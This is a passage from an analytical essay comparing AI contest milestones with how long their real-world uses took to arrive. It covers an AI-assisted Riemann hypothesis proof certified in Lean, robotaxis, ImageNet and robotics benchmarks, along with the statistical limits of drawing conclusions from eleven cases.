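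Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It was disproved ten months after the medals, so Jung was right. The "pure fantasy" verdict looks much too confident, although people can still argue about what makes a mathematician world-class.

Litt's remark is harder to judge. The proof came 16 months later, but he was right that the medals alone were no reason to expect it. Few people expected the proof even shortly before it came. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

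A trend in how long AI-solvable problems take people would have been more useful than the medals. Alexander Wei of OpenAI's olympiad team suggested thinking about problems this way in an interview with Scientific American. Up to two years earlier, he and his colleagues had often been working with school exercises that someone very good at mathematics solves in a second or two. Litt's figure of an hour and a half for an olympiad problem is 3,600 times as long as 1.5 seconds. A research problem that takes two working years, or about 4,000 hours, is about 2,700 times as long as an olympiad problem. If the first increase took 18 to 24 months, the next at the same pace would have ended between late 2026 and mid-2027.

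This calculation is easy to make in hindsight, and people had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for far longer than two years. But the pessimists mostly concluded that olympiad problems were very different from research problems. They were right, but that difference did not indicate how fast AI would improve.

### Why one correct proof is enough

Unlike a taxi, which has to drive safely on every trip, an AI system trying to prove a theorem needs to find only one valid proof. The relevant measure is therefore pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

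A model with a one in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 attempts. This method would be useless if people had to check all 3,000 proofs, but if a computer can reject the bad ones, it mainly takes computing time.

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, objected in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* that AI models often write many solutions and submit the best, which students cannot do. This is a good objection to comparing models with students, but it matters much less to a mathematician who needs only one proof that works.

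Riehl also explained that an author can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program called a proof assistant will accept it only if every step follows. A reader then needs to understand what the theorem states, but can know the proof is correct without following it. The start-up Harmonic produced formal proofs for five of the six olympiad problems in 2025. Riehl still thought AI was not quite ready to deliver results she could trust in this way.

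The Riemann proof depended on such checking. Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about 16 years to finish.

Lean's users certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they had to establish:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the version in Lean's shared mathematical library.
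2. The files compile without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem that the files prove is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Someone still has to read the statement carefully, because a proof assistant would accept a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. The statement is much shorter than the proof, though.

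Mathematicians also use AI for everyday work. The Decoder quotes Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London, who considers the best models at least as good as "a solid and indefatigable PhD student" in his area. Much of this help comes as arguments in ordinary language, which he has to check himself.

Understanding a proof takes longer than certifying it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran his own computer checks, which also found no errors, and began a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. His 265-page draft of 22 November still left unproved thirteen statements on which the proof's main inequality depends, although the Lean version proves them. Other mathematicians can already rely on the theorem, but they will need a fuller explanation to reuse the proof's ideas.

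## Which features of a milestone went with a long delay

Some contest results led to real use within months, while others still have not after more than a decade. The table covers ten contests but eleven uses, because ImageNet appears twice, for photo search and for radiology.

| Milestone | Use | Best-known forecast | First use | Wide use | Delay to first use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
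| RoboCup's first tournament, 1997 | Football against people | Robots beat the World Cup holders by 2050 | Exhibition matches only | No | 29 years so far |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | Driverless taxis | Brin, 2012: open to the public by 2017 | October 2020 | Not yet, with 14 cities in September 2026 | 12 years 11 months |
| Netflix Prize, 2009 | The full winning system | – | Never | No | No use |
| ImageNet, 2012 | Photo search | – | May 2013 | Part of Google Photos from 2015 | 7 months |
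| ImageNet, 2012 | Reading scans without a radiologist | Hinton, 2016: better than radiologists in 5 years, perhaps 10 | Not yet | No | 14 years so far |
| Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 | Finding software flaws on a large scale | – | 2026 | 2026 | About 10 years |
| CASP, 2020 | Protein structures for biologists | – | July 2021 | Database of nearly all human proteins from July 2021 | About a year |
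| OSWorld, 2024 | Personal agents | – | September 2026 | Over 10 million Muse accounts by October 2026 | A little over 2 years |
| SWE-bench Verified about half solved, early 2025 | Coding agents | – | About August 2025 for a typical surveyed user | Half of those surveyed in early 2026 | About a year to regular use |
| Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | Settling open conjectures | Jung, 2025: help with open problems within a year | May 2026 | Not measured | 10 months |
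| AI Cyber Challenge, August 2025 | Finding software flaws on a large scale | – | 2026 | Recorded flaws double in 2026 | Months |

Brin's and Hinton's forecasts are well known largely because they failed. If anyone correctly predicted photo search by 2013, few people remember it. A list of famous forecasts therefore makes forecasters look more over-optimistic than they are.

Six uses came within three years, and the other five took about ten years or more or have not come. The next table lists five features of the contest, followed by five features of the use.

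| Feature | Slow cases that had it | Quick cases that had it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepared course | Taxis, football, 2016 flaw-finding | Personal agents, mathematics, 2025 flaw-finding |
| Human rescue or help | Taxis, football | Proteins |
| One short run | Taxis | Mathematics |
| Scores almost entirely against rivals | Football | None |
| Chance to train to the test | Taxis, football, radiology | Photo search, coding agents, personal agents |
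| Interactive difficulty | Taxis, football | Personal agents |
| Errors can injure people | Taxis, football, radiology | None |
| Hard to check a result in time | Taxis, football, radiology | Personal agents |
| New physical equipment | Taxis, football | None |
| Need for official permission | Taxis, radiology | None |

### Features of the contest

Prepared courses were as common among the quick cases as among the slow ones. Olympiad problems are chosen to have solutions that a gifted student can find in an hour or two, yet AI disproved a well-known research conjecture ten months after the medals. The delay seems to depend more on what the organiser removed, such as most of the system calls in 2016.

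Whether developers could train to the test did not separate long delays from short ones either. SWE-bench's answers were on the public web, which probably inflated its scores, but programmers could run an agent's code and judge it themselves. CASP and the Netflix Prize both kept their answers hidden, yet biologists were using AlphaFold's predictions within about a year, while Netflix never ran the winning system.

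Human help during a contest suggests a long delay before real use if the system still needs that help afterwards. Waymo's cars still need human help, whereas AlphaFold no longer did when DeepMind used it to predict structures in bulk.

Only RoboCup scored its entrants almost entirely against each other. This made its progress hard to measure, but one case isn't enough to link relative scoring to a long delay. There is no clear link for single runs either, since the taxis took nearly 13 years and mathematics took ten months.

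### Features of the use

Features of the use separate the quick cases from the slow ones better. None of the quick cases involved a use where an error could directly injure someone, and none needed new machines or official permission. But for each of these obstacles, at least one slow case didn't face it either. A bad film recommendation injures nobody, and Netflix needed no permission to recommend films, but it still didn't use the winning system. Hospitals already own the scanners that radiology software depends on, so a need for new equipment can't explain the delay in radiology.

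Personal agents are the main exception to the pattern of long delays for tasks that are interactive or hard to check. Meta's agent gained ten million accounts in six weeks, but the exception is weaker than it looks because the number of accounts doesn't measure users' trust.

ImageNet is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because photo search and radiology both followed the same contest. Its course, scoring and rules therefore can't explain why photo search reached real use in seven months and radiology still hasn't. The two differed in how serious a mistake would be, how easily the user could spot it, and how closely the test images resembled the images in use.

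The two DARPA security contests differed in realism but involved much the same use of AI. Large-scale use came much sooner after the more realistic contest, but large language models had arrived between the two contests, so realism may not be the reason.

### How little eleven cases prove

Suppose three of the eleven cases share a feature that has nothing to do with delay. The chance that all three happen to fall among the five slow cases is:

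(5/11) × (4/10) × (3/9) ≈ 6%

The table alone is weak evidence for a link between dangerous errors and long delays, though the link is plausible for other reasons. With ten unrelated features, each present in three cases, there is about a 46% chance that at least one would line up this well by luck. The match would be fairly strong evidence if someone had chosen the feature in advance.

The features also tend to occur together. Robotaxis have nine of the ten. They are heavy enough to injure people, which is one reason governments require permission to run them, and a passenger can't check a turn before the car makes it. Errors that can injure people and results that are hard to check occur in exactly the same three slow cases, so their effects can't be separated using the table.

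The date of the milestone separates slow cases from quick ones better than any feature does. Five of the six uses that followed a milestone before 2020 were slow, and all five that followed a later one were quick. Software may now be reaching users faster. However, a milestone from 2025 can't yet have a ten-year delay, and if it leads to nothing, it will be years before anyone can classify it as slow. A list made in 2026 will therefore contain recent successes but few recent failures.

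The choice of endpoint can move a case from one group to the other. Coding agents count as in use here even though a programmer usually checks their work, while radiology software counts only if it works without a radiologist. Radiology software would already be in use under the coding rule, and most coding agents would still be waiting if they had to work unchecked. The taxi delay could be under 12 years if counted to 2019, when Waymo began sending cars without an employee to selected customers, or more than 19 if counted to private sales. The ten-year delay for the 2016 security contest is counted to large-scale use and could be much shorter if counted to the first customer.

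### Hidden difficulty and slow institutions

A long delay may mean that the contest did not expose technical problems, or that the technology was ready but institutions were slow or costs too high. If the first explanation is right, developers will hold the technology back even where the law and customers would accept it. If the second is right, a system that works well enough will go unused.

Robotaxis fit the first explanation, at least up to 2020. Waymo could legally send out empty cars in Phoenix, but it put an employee in most of its cars there. Radiology probably fits too, since networks that did better on ImageNet did almost no better on eye disease.

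The Netflix Prize fits the second explanation, since the winning system met the contest's target but would have taken too much engineering to adopt. Slow organisations also better explain the delay in fixing software flaws that AI finds. Maintainers had published fixes for only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

Both explanations can apply to the same technology at different times. Waymo took almost six years to grow from its first public service to 14 cities. Money, fleets and local preparation mattered more than technical problems in that period, although freeways and snow were still technically difficult.

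### The dispute over slow adoption

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the general case for the second explanation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will limit how quickly it affects society more than capability will. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also point to resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They do not treat such obstacles as permanent, and want researchers to ask how to make drug testing faster.

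One of Kapoor and colleagues' own findings fits hidden difficulty better than it fits institutions being slow to accept good work. When they tested whether leading AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers because of their quality. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. This is consistent with the quick results in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof.

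Their view allows for large changes, since the original essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, also accepts that past patterns may stop applying if AI begins to automate AI research. Even then, he argues, no milestone a company reaches in its lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

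Many chief executives of AI companies disagree, and some predict a century of progress in a few years. *AI 2027* describes a scenario of similarly fast progress. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain why they find it hard to reach a middle ground with *AI 2027*.

People who expect fast adoption have a good reply to the historical argument. Factories had to reorganise to make full use of electricity, but an AI agent can work through the screens, documents and email that a company already has. If each new model also needs less instruction and checking, better capability removes some obstacles to adoption. The rapid spread of coding agents supports this. So does Muse, since people could sign up without Meta first having to persuade millions of employers.

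The reply is most convincing where one person can decide to hand over a task. It is weaker where many people must agree, and in drug trials, where AI cannot shorten the months needed to see how a drug affects patients. Most office work does not yet provide a good test. Epoch AI's staff would have had to revise every result in their own trial, so an employer who keeps human staff is not necessarily slow to adopt AI. An agent that met an employer's full standard and still went unused for years would be a better test of the two sides' disagreement.

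They can also both be right if one is about first use and the other about wide use. Chatbots reached a large share of American adults within a few years but accounted for only a small share of work hours.

### Contests that attracted people and money

A third explanation is that some contests helped cause the use that followed. Google hired many people from the DARPA races, and they built the project that became Waymo. Most competing teams switched to neural networks because of the 2012 ImageNet result. In both cases the milestone changed what people worked on, so the delay partly measures how long that work took.

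There is no way to rerun history without the contests, and work on self-driving cars had begun long before the DARPA races.

The 2025 security contest looks more like an early sign of AI's practical use in finding security flaws than a cause of it. Its systems became open source, but general AI models such as Anthropic's found many of the flaws reported in 2026. Those models would probably have improved at finding flaws without the contest.

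Under this explanation, hiring and investment after a race are useful evidence for forecasters. A race that leads companies to spend billions on the same problem is a better sign of future use than an equally impressive race that attracts little further interest. But such spending doesn't show when that use will come, since GM sponsored the winning car and later closed its robotaxi company.

### Questions for a new milestone

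These questions follow from the cases, with those about the use first because they separated quick cases from slow ones better.

1. What will count as use, and will a person still check each result?
2. What does a failure cost, and will anyone notice it in time?
3. Does the use require new machines, permission or changes in how people work?
4. How closely do the test cases resemble the cases in use, and what did the organiser remove?
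5. How many attempts produced the score, and on how many different tasks?
6. How often did people help the system?
7. Could the developers train for these particular tasks?
8. Are companies hiring the people involved and paying for the next stage?

A recent factory trial shows how far public information can answer these questions. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest robot-control model in November 2026, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 used the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot picked metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time.

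The company did not disclose the number of trials, how long they lasted or the pace of the line. The number of failures per hour therefore depends on an assumed pace:

failures per hour = parts per hour × 0.04

At one part a minute, a robot with a 96% success rate would fail 2.4 times an hour, or about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. At two parts a minute, it would fail twice as often. The number of trials also matters, because a 96% success rate could come from a short demonstration or a long test.

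| Possible record | 95% confidence interval for success | Failures per hour at one part a minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 of 25 | 80% to 99% | 0.4 to 12 |
| 96 of 100 | 90% to 98% | 0.9 to 6 |
| 960 of 1,000 | 95% to 97% | 1.8 to 3.2 |

It is also unclear whether a success means one bracket or a full container. If it means one bracket, a container holds ten, and failures are independent, the robot would fill only about 66% of containers without a mistake.

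Whether 96% is good enough depends on what happens after a failure. By the break-even rule, the average failure can waste up to 24 times as much work as a success saves, because 0.96/0.04 is 24. If each correctly placed bracket saves a worker 20 seconds, then, ignoring the price of the robot, the system is worthwhile if the average failure wastes less than eight minutes of work. A dropped bracket might take seconds to pick up, but a wrong one that reached a car or stopped the line could waste far more.

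智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) quotes Jeff Cardenas, head of the robot's maker, Apptronik. Cardenas, who has a product to sell, said that a few weeks of extra training greatly improved the model and that it did only slightly worse on the real line than in practice. The robot had trained for that particular job, so the 96% success rate does not show how well it would do a new one.

In laboratory tests of other tasks, the model's success rate was 100% for picking up pastries with tongs, 93% for closing a toolbox lid, 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan and 40% for folding trousers. A factory can choose a task with a high success rate, while a household would want help with most of these tasks.

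Like the slow cases, the trial needs an expensive machine that could injure someone. But brackets do not react to the robot, a worker or camera could check a container before the parts reach a car, and a factory can keep people out of the robot's way. These features suggest a shorter delay for sorting parts than for robotaxis, and a much longer one for a general household robot.

### A simulated humanoid with ten tasks

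Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gives much more detail about its trials, although the robot was simulated. Each AI model controlled a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands on ten household and industrial tasks. It practised each task five times and then, keeping only its own notes and code, tried ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

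The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Treating these as independent attempts with the same chance of success gives a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 70%. But success varied widely by task. The model succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, while no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

The interval therefore overstates the uncertainty for new scenes of the same ten tasks, because the model's results on several of them hardly varied, but it understates the uncertainty for chores in general. Even if the ten tasks had been a random sample of chores, the interval would be at least as wide as 39% to 83%, and the real uncertainty is greater because they were not.

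The factory's 96% and the simulator's 61% do not show which robot is better, because Apollo 2 had weeks of training for one real job, while GPT-6.2 Astra had five practice runs at each of ten simulated jobs. The factory result is better evidence about sorting brackets, and the simulation about how quickly a model can learn a new task. Artificial Analysis also gives the model an overall score of 71.0, which readers could easily mistake for its success rate, but that score includes partial credit.

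Tests on physical robots show rapid improvement. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports results from XDOF, a robotics company that has a two-armed robot attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. With 480 attempts per model, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The same test shows how quickly a record of failure can go out of date. Earlier models had failed in all 143 valid attempts to spread out a T-shirt. By the rule of three, this ruled out a success rate above about 2% for those models as a group, but not for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which managed the task.

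Success on a fixed set of tasks can also come from training on them. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of challenges says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers, which beat his challenges within months. He explains that a person first guides a robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model learns from those examples. That may be practical for a factory job the robot will repeat all day, but a household robot would need to handle tasks nobody had demonstrated.

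Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. If the recent pace holds, Playground expects the best system to finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark within a year, for about $12 each. That forecast extrapolates a year ahead from three months of progress, and the company notes that robots are still slow. An 80% success rate is also low for a factory, where a robot handling one part a minute would fail 12 times an hour.
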